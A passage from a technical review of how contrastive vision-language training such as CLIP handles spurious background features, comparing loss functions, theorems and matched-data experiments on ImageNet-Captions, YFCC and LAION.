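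As with the coloured digits in Case 4, captions that name both the animal and the grass can remove the softmax loss's reward for treating grass as evidence of a cow, if the text encoder represents the two separately. Naming the grass may be safer for pictures in which the animal is hard to see, because if their captions contain only "cow" or "camel", the image encoder has to rely on the grass to predict the word.

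With both image encoders, captions that left out the colour gave better results on ColoredCOCO than captions that named it. But with only one result per model and such low accuracies, it would be premature to base a captioning policy on the difference.

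## Nonlinear encoders and other contrastive losses

The theorems in Cases 1 to 4 describe linear encoders trained with the linearized loss, while CLIP consists of deep networks trained with the softmax loss. *TRACER* (2026) notes that theorists often justify replacing the softmax loss with the linearized one by showing that the gradients match apart from the weight on each pair, but the final models can still differ. The next two calculations test how much this matters for spurious features in the cow and camel model from Case 1. Neither calculation appears in the paper by Xue and colleagues, which analyses only the linearized loss.

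### Penalizing scores instead of weights

The spectral contrastive loss, which *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) credits to HaoChen and colleagues (2021), also has an exact solution for linear encoders. For image-caption pairs with similarity $s$, it is

$$L=-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[s]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[s^2].$$

Like the linearized loss, the spectral contrastive loss rewards high similarity for true pairs. It also penalizes scores far from zero for mismatched pairs, whereas the linearized loss penalizes large weights. *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows that minimizing a multi-modal loss of this kind amounts to approximating a table of how often each image occurs with each caption.

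Suppose the encoders are linear, the data unlimited and the noise negligible, and the captions report both features in full. With $s=u^\top Mv$, the loss is $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^\top C)+\mathrm{tr}(M^\top CMC)$, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives $CMC=C$, so $M=C^{-1}$. The linearized loss gave a multiple of $C$ itself. For $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}=0$ and $p=1$, the two matrices are

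$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the neutral cow prompt $(1,0)$, an image now scores $z_{\text{core}}-z_{\text{spu}}$ instead of $2z_{\text{core}}+z_{\text{spu}}$, so grass lowers the score for "cow". A cow on sand scores $2+g$, where $g$ is a standard normal variable, and the model is right 97.7% of the time. A cow on grass scores $g$, and the model is right 50% of the time. The linearized loss gave the opposite pattern, with 69.1% on sand and 93.3% on grass.

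The reason is that the background predicts how cow-like an animal will look. The difference $z_{\text{core}}-z_{\text{spu}}$ measures how much more cow-like the animal looks than its background predicts. This difference is large for a cow on sand and zero for an average cow on grass. Among the 20 hand-made pictures from the linear model, the faint cow on sand would score 1.24, but the faint cow on grass would score −0.11 and count as a camel.

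Removing the correlation between features in this way is called whitening. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) argues for it in linear classifiers fitted to embeddings, but whitening overcorrects here.

The spectral loss also changes the result for strong backgrounds. If the background has strength $\mu$, as in Case 4, the score becomes $z_{\text{core}}-z_{\text{spu}}/\mu$, and the strength cancels. At $\mu=2$, accuracy on conflict examples stays at 97.7%, compared with 15.9% under the linearized loss. The threshold in Wang and colleagues' theorem therefore comes from the linearized loss, not from contrastive learning in general.

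The result is similar in Case 2. When $\beta=1/3$ and the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, the linearized loss needs more than 1,792 pairs of classes for perfect accuracy. The spectral loss needs more than 10 pairs, however strong the spurious feature is.

### The best possible softmax score

CLIP's softmax loss has no comparable formula for linear encoders, but its best score is known if the encoders can represent any function. Take an image $x$ and several captions, one of which belongs to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $t$ is the right one is proportional to $p(t\mid x)/p(t)$, which measures how much more likely the text is for this image than for images in general. The softmax reproduces these probabilities if

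$$\frac{s(x,t)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}+\text{constant}.$$

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states this result for the two-way loss that CLIP uses. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) finds the same best score for losses that classify each pair separately as true or mismatched. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, uses a loss of that type. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes SigLIP as replacing the softmax with a sigmoid for each pair.

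With unrestricted encoders, switching between these losses would therefore not change which prompt scores highest. The same is true of the spectral loss, whose best score is the ratio $p(t\mid x)/p(t)$ without the logarithm. So the spectral loss's odd preference for cows on sand comes from combining it with linear encoders.

How the ideal model uses the background depends on the captions. If the captions are only labels, $p(t\mid x)$ is the class probability, so the model makes the same predictions as the supervised classifier in Case 1 that computes the exact training probabilities. When one image in 2,001 is an exception, it gets 0.3% of conflict examples right.

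Now suppose the captions report both features almost exactly, each with a small random error of standard deviation $\delta$. For image features $u$ and caption features $v$,

$$\ln p(v\mid u)=-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\delta^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The prompts $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ are equally probable by symmetry. Subtracting their scores cancels the background, which is equally far from both prompts, and leaves $2u_1/\delta^2$, where $u_1$ is the image's core feature. The model therefore classifies by the animal alone, and its accuracy is 84.1% on both conflict and agreement examples, which is the best possible overall.

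The next table compares the three solutions, with $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ close to 0 and $p$ close to 1. Each cell gives accuracy on conflict examples, then on agreement examples. In the first three rows, the captions report both features in full.

| Captions and cow prompt | Linearized loss, linear encoders | Spectral loss, linear encoders | Softmax loss, unrestricted encoders |
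|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions, prompt $(1,0)$ | 69.1% / 93.3% | 97.7% / 50.0% | 84.1% / 84.1% |
| Full captions, prompt $(1,0.5)$ | 65.5% / 94.5% | 84.1% / 84.1% | 69.1% / 93.3% |
| Full captions, prompt $(1,1)$ | 63.1% / 95.2% | 0% / 100% | 50.0% / 97.7% |
| Label captions | 50.0% / 97.7% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

The spectral loss has the highest accuracy on conflict examples when the prompt is neutral and the lowest when the prompt contains as much grass as the average cow picture. The linearized loss is the least sensitive to the prompt. A theorem that fixes both the loss and the prompt can therefore make contrastive learning look much more or much less robust than it would with a slightly different prompt.

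### A prompt unlike any caption

The 84.1% for the ideal softmax model depends on the neutral prompt, a text that never occurs in training. The prompt has a background value of 0, while every full caption in this data model has one close to +1 or −1. For the prompt, $p(t\mid x)$ and $p(t)$ are both practically zero, so its score hardly affects the training loss. The formula determines this score, but a trained network could give a different one with almost no increase in loss.

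Many web captions name an animal and say nothing about its surroundings, and in this model such captions make the problem worse. Suppose some share of captions, chosen at random, say only "cow" or "camel". The probability of the text "cow" for a given image is then that share times the probability that the image shows a cow. The share cancels when we compare the two words, which leaves the supervised classifier's probabilities. An ideal softmax model would therefore get 0.3% of conflict examples right with the prompt "cow", however detailed its other captions were.

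The difference comes from what the prompt means. The prompt $(1,0)$ describes a cow of exactly average appearance on neutral ground, and the model matches images to that description. The word "cow" also covers cows that look like camels, so the background helps predict whether the word applies, as in Case 5.

CLIP's encoders also cannot produce every possible table of scores, because their embeddings have fixed length and limited size, the standard design that *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes. Training may not find the best table they can produce.

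### A guarantee that a background classifier can meet

*Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the softmax loss itself. Its main theorem allows encoders of any form and batches of limited size. In the paper's data model, an image and its caption share a feature that takes one of $K$ values, such as a stop sign. Given that feature, the rest of the image, such as a blue sky, is independent of the rest of the caption.

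Theorem 4.2 and its corollary assume that a good scoring function exists, with values between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, this function scores matching images and texts higher than mismatched ones by at least $\gamma$. Its scores must also vary little among images, or among texts, that have the same shared feature. Under these assumptions, if a trained model's loss is within $\epsilon$ of this function's loss, the model's zero-shot error is at most $\epsilon'/\ln 2$. Here $\epsilon'$ grows with $\epsilon$, $\alpha$, the variation in scores and $2Be^{-\gamma/\tau}$, where $B$ is the batch size.

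Chen and colleagues illustrate the last term with $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, which makes the exponential about 0.000045. But with CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, the whole term is about 3, so the error bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Doubling the margin to 0.2 reduces the term to about 0.0001. The theorem is therefore informative for CLIP only if the margin is large enough compared with the temperature.

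The data model includes features that only the image contains, but none is treated as spurious. The cow and camel example still fits the model if labels serve as captions. Suppose one image in 2,001 is an exception to the usual pairing of animal and background. A scoring function that uses only the background then separates right from wrong captions by the full margin of 2 about 99.9% of the time. A function that uses the animal's shape does so less reliably, because the shapes overlap. The assumption is therefore easier to meet with the background than with the animal.

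The theorem bounds the average error on data like the training data. Chen and colleagues say that it extends to shifted data if a measure of the distance between the two distributions is bounded. In the cow example, conflict examples go from one in 2,001 images to one in two after the shift, which makes them about 1,000 times as common. A model with an average training error of 0.05% could misclassify all of them, and its error after the shift would then be 50%.

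Their analysis is more informative about why the loss should compare captions at all. In a linear example, they replace the contrastive loss with the squared distance between an image's embedding and its caption. Each text also has an irrelevant feature, which one can think of as its phrasing, that takes one value in a third of captions and another in the rest. The best image embedding includes the average of this feature, so a prompt with the more common phrasing gains an advantage of 1/3 over one with the rarer phrasing. If two classes otherwise differ by less than that, the prompt for the wrong class can score higher.

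The contrastive loss can avoid this error. In Case 5, squared distance gave the background less weight than the linearized loss did, but the prompts there had no irrelevant phrasing. Corollary 5.7 also guarantees only a small error from squared distance, at least $1/(3K)$, or 0.03% for 1,000 classes.

Their experiments do not show how much this matters. Models trained on Conceptual Captions with CLIP's loss scored 63.9% on CIFAR-10, while those trained with a loss that only pulled true pairs together scored 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. But a model can minimize the second loss by giving every image and caption the same embedding, which would explain the low score. This cannot happen in the corollary, where the text embeddings are fixed.

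### Learning the signal or memorizing the noise

Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, follow nonlinear encoders through training. Each encoder has one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. An image consists of two parts,

$$x=(y\mu,\ \xi),$$

where $y$ is the class, +1 or −1, $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector, and $\xi$ is random noise unrelated to the class. The caption has the same form, with its own noise and a signal at least 2.66 times as strong.

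The paper compares training on image-caption pairs with training on pairs made up of an image and a slightly altered copy of it. Both methods reach an arbitrarily low training loss. In Theorem 4.2, the image-only encoder memorizes noise, and its error on a later classification task stays above a fixed level. In Theorem 4.3, the encoder trained with captions learns the signal, and its error approaches zero.

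The altered copy retains most of the original image's noise, so an encoder can match the two by memorizing that noise. An image and its caption have unrelated noise and share only the signal. The caption's stronger signal also helps the image encoder learn the image's signal faster, because each encoder's updates depend on the other's output. In a simulation with 100 training examples, accuracy on shifted test data approached 100% with captions and stayed around 50% without them.

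This theorem concerns noise rather than spurious features, because the noise is unrelated to the class even in training. It also uses image-only contrastive learning as the comparison, which leaves open whether captions do better than labels. The final classifier is a linear model fitted to the embeddings rather than one built from prompts.

Huang and colleagues also use labels during contrastive training, drawing mismatched pairs only from different classes. This removes the same-class comparisons that Xue and colleagues consider essential in Case 1. So even if both theorems apply to CLIP, they explain its behaviour by different mechanisms.

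Huang and colleagues do include a spurious feature, colour, in an experiment with digits. In training, 77.5% of zeros were red and 77.5% of ones were green, and they swapped the two colours in the test set. The model trained with captions scored 82.1% on the test set, and the image-only model scored 12.7%. Because they also changed 10% of the labels at random, even a model that identified every digit correctly would score only about 90%.

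The size of this gap is weak evidence about the contrastive loss. The experiment replaced the text encoder with the perfect caption code from Case 4, so the multi-modal model received the digit as part of its training target, while the image-only model did not. In Case 4, this kind of training had no consistent advantage over ordinary supervised learning.

Newer theory of nonlinear networks does include spurious features, but the networks are trained on labels instead of captions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks that must learn a class determined by a combination of two features, neither of which is informative alone. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the shortcut suppresses learning of that combination, even with enough data to learn it if there were no shortcut. A network can also retain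 both the shortcut and the signal, in separate groups of neurons. These results parallel the supervised failures in Cases 1 and 2, but the paper does not analyze whether contrastive learning would do better.

*Beyond Objective Expressivity* (2026) studies whether nonlinear encoders train well in multi-modal contrastive learning. It traces poor alignment to encoders that stretch small changes in their input very unevenly, which it measures with the condition number of the encoder's matrix of derivatives. Encoders designed to avoid this retrieved matching data better under every contrastive loss tested, so the loss alone does not determine what a deep model learns. However, the experiments do not separate core from spurious features.

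### When one feature is enough to find the match

A contrastive model only has to match pairs, and one easy feature is sometimes enough to do that. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with images alone in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They say an encoder suppresses a feature if changing the feature doesn't change the distribution of embeddings. They assume that the features are independent and that each is uniformly distributed on a sphere, and they let the number of mismatched images go to infinity.

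Proposition 1 states that for any feature, one encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it both reach the lowest possible loss. An encoder that records only colour gives both copies of an image the same embedding and spreads different images evenly over the sphere. An encoder that records only shape reaches the same loss, so further training would not necessarily make either encoder learn the feature it is missing.

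They tested this on Trifeature, a set of images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Among 33 encoders trained with different settings, those with a lower contrastive loss tended to make fewer errors in predicting colour but more in predicting shape and texture. In a second test, they placed copies of a handwritten digit over photographs of objects. Among seven encoders, those with a lower loss tended to recognise the digit better and the object worse.

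Temperature changed which features the encoders learned. At a high temperature they represented colour well and the other features badly, and at a low temperature they represented the other features well and colour badly. This is a concern for the theorems in Cases 1 to 4, because the linearized loss approximates the softmax loss only at high temperatures, where the encoders in these experiments favoured the easiest feature. However, the features in Trifeature were independent, so colour was a shortcut for matching images but was not spuriously correlated with any shape.

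Robinson and colleagues also proved that if all the images in a comparison share a feature, minimizing the loss makes the encoder suppress that feature. This fits the result in Case 1, where comparing cows only with other cows removed the weight on the background.

As a remedy, they proposed implicit feature modification, which lowers the similarity of each true pair by a fixed amount and raises that of the mismatched pairs. This weakens whatever feature the encoder currently uses to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. Training on the average of the modified loss and the usual one improved the prediction of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures they tried.

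Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, built a similar shortcut into image-caption data. They drew the digits of a unique number on each training image and added the same digits to the end of its captions. The images came from COCO and Flickr30k, another collection with five captions per image. They then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

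The next table shows how well the models matched images and captions when the test data contained no numbers. The score is the sum of six retrieval percentages, so the maximum is 600. The last two columns show models trained on numbered data with a remedy. The first remedy makes the model reconstruct the meaning of each caption from its embedding, and the second is implicit feature modification.

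| Model and data | No numbers in training | Numbers in training | Numbers, with reconstruction | Numbers, with feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned almost nothing about the photographs apart from the numbers. CLIP retained some of its earlier ability but did worse than before fine-tuning. When the test data contained numbers, both models matched every pair correctly. Numbers that appeared only in the images or only in the captions did not reduce CLIP's performance and reduced VSE++'s at most slightly. The damage therefore came from the link between the number in the image and the number in the caption, not from the digits covering part of the picture.

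Bleeker and colleagues also state a theorem that goes further than this evidence. They conclude that if an image has two captions with different details, contrastive learning never retains everything the captions describe. Their argument assumes that each training step removes whatever the current caption leaves out, but the softmax loss does not require this. The best score derived above uses $p(t\mid x)$ for every possible caption, so an ideal model would retain "red car" for one caption and "on a street" for the other. Compared with the theorem, the experiments are better evidence that networks fall short of this ideal when an easier solution is available.

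They are also evidence against one property of the linear model. Under the linearized loss, each weight depends only on its own entry in the cross-covariance matrix, so if the embedding is large enough, adding a number to every pair would leave the weight on the cow unchanged. With the softmax loss, features compete, because once the number makes the right caption almost certain, recognizing the animal reduces the loss very little. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for a special case: the margin between true and false pairs stays close to the temperature $\tau$, because the gradient shrinks exponentially once the margin reaches that size.

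This competition could help or hurt robustness. If a network learns the cow first, there is less to gain from learning the grass, and if it learns the grass first, there is less to gain from learning the cow. A unique number is an extreme case because it identifies a single caption. Grass fits the captions of thousands of pictures, so a model that has learned only grass still has to find other features to tell those pictures apart.

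## Experiments on matched data, and whether the theorems predict them

In the same theoretical model of cows and camels, contrastive training can look far more robust than training on labels, or no better, depending on the loss, the captions and the prompt. Matched-data experiments test what happens in practice by training both ways on the same images. Fang and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments and attributed CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its training images.

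The robustness gain to be explained is large. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

### ImageNet photographs with their original text

The comparison requires images with both class labels and ordinary text. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and a 2011 release listed the web address of every image. Of these 14.2 million addresses, 642,147 pointed to Flickr images in the benchmark's classes. Fang and colleagues used the addresses to retrieve each photograph's title, description and tags. They kept only the images in the standard training set and removed offensive text, which left 463,622 captioned photographs. They named this dataset ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the class name for 94% of the images and has a median length of 17 words.

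They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same type of encoder, with a linear layer added, on the class labels. They also trained both kinds of model on smaller subsets to get a trend line for each. The two lines were roughly the same, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

With all the data, the label-trained model was much more accurate on ImageNet, at 48.7% against 31.5%. Their appendices make it possible to compare the methods at equal accuracy. Label-trained models that used 30% and 40% of the images scored 29.3% and 33.8% on ImageNet, so interpolating between them gives the expected results of a label-trained model at 31.5%:

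| Test set | Contrastive, with captions | Labels, same ImageNet accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 24.0% | 25.3% | −1.3 |
| Renditions | 10.9% | 11.9% | −1.0 |
| Sketches | 2.7% | 4.1% | −1.4 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1% | 6.9% | +2.2 |
| Average | 11.7% | 12.1% | −0.4 |

On average, captions and the contrastive loss together gave no effective robustness. The exception is ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles against random backgrounds and is the only one of the four test sets designed to separate objects from their usual surroundings. Contrastive models trained on at least half of the pairs were consistently about two points ahead on it.

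This could be a sign of the advantage that Xue and colleagues predict. But ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, most of them household objects. Flickr users may name a chair more reliably than a breed of dog, which would make the contrastive model better at these objects than its average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes suggests.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether half a million captions were too few to learn language from. They started the text encoder from OpenAI's trained weights, which raised ImageNet accuracy to 35.6%, or 38.3% when they kept those weights fixed. Neither change improved effective robustness. Replacing the Flickr text with templates such as "A photo of a" plus the class name raised accuracy further, to 50.5%, but again did not improve effective robustness.

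Their separate tests of prompts and of the contrastive loss provide less evidence about the theorems. They tried more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names on a trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy so much that mixing in random guesses would have raised it equally. This rules out the wording of the prompts as the source of CLIP's robustness. In the theorems, however, the prompt matters because it replaces a classifier fitted to biased labels, and changing the wording does not test the effect of that replacement.

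To test the effect of the contrastive loss, they evaluated several methods that learn by matching altered copies of ImageNet images, without text. These models had little or no effective robustness. Xue and colleagues would also expect this result, because these methods use no captions and still need a classifier trained on labels.

### Labels on web images

ImageNet-Captions shows that language adds no average gain in robustness on ImageNet's photographs. To show that web images can provide the gain without language, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP does become more robust. They searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept the images that matched exactly one class, which left only 1.7 million labeled images, or 11.4% of the set.

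That was too little to train a good classifier from scratch, and the best attempt reached 5.7% on ImageNet. So they first trained an encoder on all the YFCC images with SimCLR, which matches altered copies of an image, and then fine-tuned it on the labels for one epoch. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model with the same architecture, also trained on YFCC, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. If the averages cover the same four test sets as the table above, both models score about 4.5 points higher on the shifted sets than models trained on ImageNet-Captions labels with the same ImageNet accuracy.

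This comparison removes the text encoder and the prompts but keeps contrastive learning, since SimCLR also uses a contrastive loss. It shows that the gain on YFCC does not require matching images to captions. It also helps explain why CLIP lost robustness when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to its embeddings. They used labelled images from ImageNet, whereas Fang and colleagues used labelled images from YFCC. Fitting a classifier to labels therefore does not have to destroy robustness, and the choice of labelled images seems to matter more.

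Feuer, Joshi and Hegde obtained less uniform results without the SimCLR step in *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022). They too derived labels by searching captions for class names, then trained ordinary classifiers on them. Classifiers trained on images from LAION and Conceptual Captions were sometimes more robust than models trained with CLIP's loss, but those trained on YFCC were always less robust. With the same 2.2 million YFCC images, for instance, the CLIP model scored 16.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% under distribution shift, while the classifier scored 15.1% and 8.4%.

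The loss or the captions may explain part of the YFCC result, but the labels found by searching YFCC's text may also be poor. Feuer and colleagues found that classifiers cope badly with wrong labels. When they trained classifiers on YFCC or LAION images of 100 classes with no human-checked labels, the classifiers learned nothing, while models trained on those images with CLIP's loss still reached about 40% accuracy.

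To compare the losses at higher accuracy, they built CaptionNet, a collection of captioned images for 100 ImageNet classes. These are some of the results, with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images first and the average over four shifted sets second:

| Training images | CLIP's loss | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes | 57.4% / 21.7% | 80.1% / 33.3% |
| The same, plus LAION images of these classes | 58.3% / 31.7% | 81.1% / 43.8% |
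| The same ImageNet photographs, plus YFCC images of these classes | 63.7% / 25.4% | 77.3% / 36.1% |
| The same ImageNet photographs, plus 3.9 million YFCC images of 1,000 classes | 69.8% / 32.7% | 55.3% / 17.9% |

The second row is strong evidence that the images matter. Adding LAION images raised accuracy under shift by 10.0 points with CLIP's loss and 10.5 with labels, while ordinary accuracy rose by only about one point. The first row also agrees with the ImageNet-Captions result when models of equal accuracy are compared. A classifier trained on labels taken from the photographs' titles scored 57.9% and 21.4%, almost the same as the CLIP model.

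The contrastive model does better in the last row. Most of the added images show classes that are not in the test, and they helped only the model trained with captions. This is consistent with inter-class feature sharing (Case 2), but the classifier was also trained on many more noisy labels.

Shi and colleagues question whether web-trained CLIP models have any effective robustness to explain. When they controlled only for ImageNet accuracy, their CLIP models averaged 2.59 points of effective robustness if trained on YFCC and 5.96 if trained on LAION. When they also controlled for accuracy on held-out web images, the averages fell to 0.77 and 0.00. But every model they trained only on web data used the contrastive loss, so the second control could remove an effect of the loss along with the effect of the images.

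### Newer comparisons and changes of data

Crabbé and colleagues confirmed the contrast between datasets. Zero-shot CLIP models were robust to ImageNet's natural distribution shifts when trained on YFCC, Conceptual Captions, LAION or DataComp (another large web collection), but not when trained on ImageNet-Captions.

Kempf and colleagues added pictures in other styles to ImageNet-Captions. This made both CLIP and classifiers trained on labels more robust, but the CLIP models kept a small, consistent lead. They suggest that richer captions may be the reason. But the added pictures had no captions, so Kempf and colleagues wrote some from templates with the class name and, about half the time, the style. If captions caused the advantage, it must have come from the Flickr text of the photographs or from naming the style.

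Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with DINO, which learns from images alone, training both with the same architecture on the same 10 million DataComp images. Linear classifiers on the CLIP and DINO encoders scored 65.8% and 66.4% on ImageNet, and 53.0% and 53.5% on ImageNet-V2. The result agrees with that of Fang and colleagues, but it is a weak test of the theorems because the classifiers were fitted to labels instead of using prompts, and because ImageNet-V2 is a mild shift on which nearly all models follow the same linear trend between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that data scale governs robustness, although they did not vary it.

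Other studies keep CLIP's loss and change the data. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP on six web sources and found that no source was best on every test. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Mixing YFCC and LAION produced robustness between that of the two sources, even when the total number of images doubled. Making the data more diverse by adding a second source can therefore dilute the benefit of the first.

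*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered CLIP's training images by style. This changed CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and renditions but hardly affected it on test sets of natural photographs. Much of CLIP's gain on artwork therefore depends on training on artwork. The result is little evidence of whether CLIP relies on backgrounds, such as the grass behind a cow.

### What the theorems predict

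Xue and colleagues show that their mechanisms work fully only when captions contain certain details, and the text in ImageNet-Captions seems to contain few of them. In the three examples Fang and colleagues print, a picture of a drake is titled "Reflected Duck" and has tags that include lake, water and bird, a picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night" and has tags for the phone and for black-and-white photography, and a picture of a rocking chair has text that jokes about the absence of someone's mother. All three texts name the object but say almost nothing about what that particular duck or phone looks like. Three examples are weak evidence, and Fang and colleagues counted only class names, languages and lengths, so it is unknown how often the dataset's text includes the necessary details.

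For feature sharing, even a rough idea of caption length is enough. Theorem 5.4 (Case 3) requires the average caption to mention more than

$$\frac{(1+\beta)\alpha^2-1+\beta}{(1-\beta)\beta^2}$$

core features of other classes. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the spurious feature and $\beta$ is how strongly features appear in other classes' images. The label-trained classifier fails only if $\alpha$ is above 1. At $\alpha=1$ the expression simplifies to $2/(\beta(1-\beta))$, which is never less than 8, and it grows with $\alpha$. So whenever labels fail in this model, a caption has to name more than eight other things for contrastive training to succeed. Few texts of 17 words do that.

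The next table compares all the cases with ImageNet-Captions:

| Result | Main assumptions | Does ImageNet-Captions meet them? | Prediction there | What Fang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: varied core feature | Captions report the exact look of the object; the background is a very reliable cue | Captions: apparently not. Background: not measured | None without detailed captions | No average gain |
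| Case 2: feature sharing | Captions report every feature; core and spurious features are independent in other classes | No | None, because the captions are incomplete | No average gain |
| Case 3, Theorem 5.2: less detail about the object | Linear encoders and linearized loss; captions at least give the class | Captions: mostly. Encoders and loss: no | A smaller gain, but still 50% on conflict examples against at most 33% for labels | No average gain; conflict examples not tested |
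| Case 3, Theorem 5.4: fewer objects named | As in Case 2, but captions may omit objects | Only the omissions | No gain | No average gain |
| Case 4: strong background | The background is much stronger than the object | Not measured | Many errors on conflict examples; no prediction about labels | Conflict examples not tested |
| Case 5: omitted background | All captions omit the same features; images reveal the rest exactly; training is perfect | No | None | No direct test |
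| Ideal softmax model with label captions | Unlimited data; encoders can represent any function | Only in part | Same predictions as a classifier trained on labels | Nearly the same trend line |

No row contradicts the experiment outright, but this is only weak support for the theorems, because in most rows the assumptions fail or nobody has measured the relevant quantity. The theorems and experiments agree most clearly in the last row and in the row for Theorem 5.4.

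Theorem 5.2 fits the experiments less well, because it still predicts an advantage for contrastive training when captions are only labels (Case 3). Predicting no gain requires switching to the softmax loss, which the theorem does not cover.

### Were the captions too poor?

The theorems and the experiments could both be right if contrastive learning gives robustness only when captions are rich, and the text in ImageNet-Captions is too poor. Varying the text while keeping the same kind of images tests this explanation. Fang and colleagues trained a model on titles alone, which scored 26.2% on ImageNet and averaged 10.3% on the four shifted sets. For models trained on titles, tags and descriptions together, interpolating between the results for different subsets of the data gives an average of about 9.8% at the same ImageNet accuracy. The extra text improved accuracy in general but did not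 lift the model above the trend. On ObjectNet, the title-only model also scored higher than the full-text model at equal ImageNet accuracy, so the small advantage there did not grow with richer text.

Feuer and colleagues found that adding machine-written captions to the titles of their ImageNet photographs changed nothing. When they instead deleted every word that was not part of a prompt or a class name, ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6% and accuracy under shift fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. The ratio of accuracy under shift to ordinary accuracy hardly changed, from 0.378 to 0.372. The deleted words had therefore helped the model recognize the classes, but mostly by moving it along the trend that relates the two accuracies.

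Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, report that more descriptive text makes CLIP more robust on ImageNet-Captions, but by "robust" they mean less biased towards classes that are common in the training data. Even with template captions, CLIP was less biased than an ordinary classifier. They traced this to the batches, each of which contains only some of the classes. When they trained a classifier, without captions, to choose among a random subset of classes at each step, it became about as balanced as CLIP with template captions. None of the theorems includes this effect.

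These tests cover only a narrow range of captions, none of which describes each object in the detail that Case 1 requires. The results for YFCC are harder to reconcile with the explanation. YFCC's captions are titles and descriptions from Flickr, and the text in ImageNet-Captions also comes from Flickr. If such text were too poor to make a model robust, neither dataset should produce robust models, but CLIP models trained on YFCC are robust by the usual measure, while those trained on ImageNet-Captions are not.

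YFCC is about 32 times larger, but the explanation still fails, because the weights in the theorems depend on the fraction of captions that mention a detail, not on the total number of mentions. More pairs only reduce the noise. More classes don't help either, because each caption must mention more than eight other features however many classes there are. Ordinary web captions are also too short to meet this requirement, so feature sharing in the form of Theorem 5.4 cannot explain CLIP's original gain.

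LAION's captions don't seem to be better than YFCC's either. Feuer and colleagues compared the text of the two datasets by length, language and variety of words. YFCC scored slightly better on these measures, although the models trained on LAION were more robust. The measures are crude and would miss a difference in how often captions describe the object itself.

The explanation must also account for the classifiers that match CLIP on web images. These classifiers see at most one word of each caption, so they cannot use any description of the cow or mention of a bare tree. The first data model of Xue and colleagues does offer a reason for their success, if the background is a less reliable cue in web images. The next table gives accuracy on conflict examples in that model for $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$ and a background that hardly varies. The classifier in the second column computes the exact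 training probabilities and memorizes nothing:

| Agreement examples in training | Labels | Contrastive, class-only captions | Contrastive, full captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| 90% | 46.1% | 57.9% | 72.6% |
| 75% | 67.4% | 69.1% | 77.3% |

More varied images help the label-trained classifier most, and at 75% it almost matches contrastive training with class-only captions. One account that fits the results is that, on ImageNet's photographs, the captions act like labels and the softmax loss gives no advantage. Web images show objects in more varied surroundings, so both methods would become robust and the choice between them would matter little.

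If this account is right, the theorems hold but don't explain CLIP's gain. In the table, lowering the share of agreement examples from 99.95% to 75% raises the label-trained classifier's accuracy by 67 points, about as much as full captions and the contrastive loss together do in the first row. The model of Xue and colleagues therefore also supports the conclusion of Fang and colleagues. Whether web images have weaker links between objects and backgrounds is a separate question. The experiments on artwork suggest that at least part of the gain has a simpler source, familiarity with the style.

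### Averages and conflict examples

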